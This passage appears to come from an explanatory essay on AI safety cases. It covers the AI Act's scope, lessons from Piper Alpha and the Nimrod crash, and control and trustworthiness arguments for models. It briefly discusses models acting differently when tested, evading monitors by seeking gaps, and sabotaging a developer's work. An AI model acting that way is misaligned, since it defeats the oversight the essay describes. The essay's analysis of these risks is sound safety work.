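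A company that builds such a model into a product can supply the missing limits. For example, a hospital might use one only to draft discharge letters, which a doctor then checks, and a safety engineer could analyse that use. But many people use the model directly. The amended AI Act's definition of a safety component excludes systems intended solely for assistance or convenience. A chatbot that its maker intends as a general assistant is therefore not a safety component, even if thousands of people a day ask it about their medicines. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but Nolte and colleagues found legal problems with the cybersecurity requirements in those rules too.

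Developers have begun to offer safety cases instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why the precautions are adequate, so the method can handle a new technology that has no detailed rules.

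*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several kinds of argument that an AI developer could use to show that a model is safe. An inability argument is that the model can't cause a particular disaster, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence is that the model fails at easier tasks that anyone causing the disaster would have to master. This works only if the testers elicited the model's best performance, and the argument can't be made for a newer model that passes the tests. A control argument is that monitors and restrictions would stop the model even if it were capable and badly motivated. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even without those safeguards. This is the hardest to support, because a model might behave differently when it detects a test.

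With these arguments, a developer has to show only that the model won't do a few specific things, rather than that it behaves correctly in general. That is more manageable, but the list of disasters has to be complete. The statistical evidence is also weak. If testers try 300 attacks and a monitor catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of similar attacks. That limit doesn't cover a capable model looking for a gap, because the model would not choose its attacks at random from the testers' list.

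A safety case can also just confirm what the people preparing it already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

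AI developers face the same temptation, with more commercial pressure and a much shorter record. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its developers. The report concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", without giving a number. The evaluation group METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but not all of its reasoning. An offshore operator must submit its safety case to a regulator before production starts, whereas Anthropic published this report months after releasing the model.
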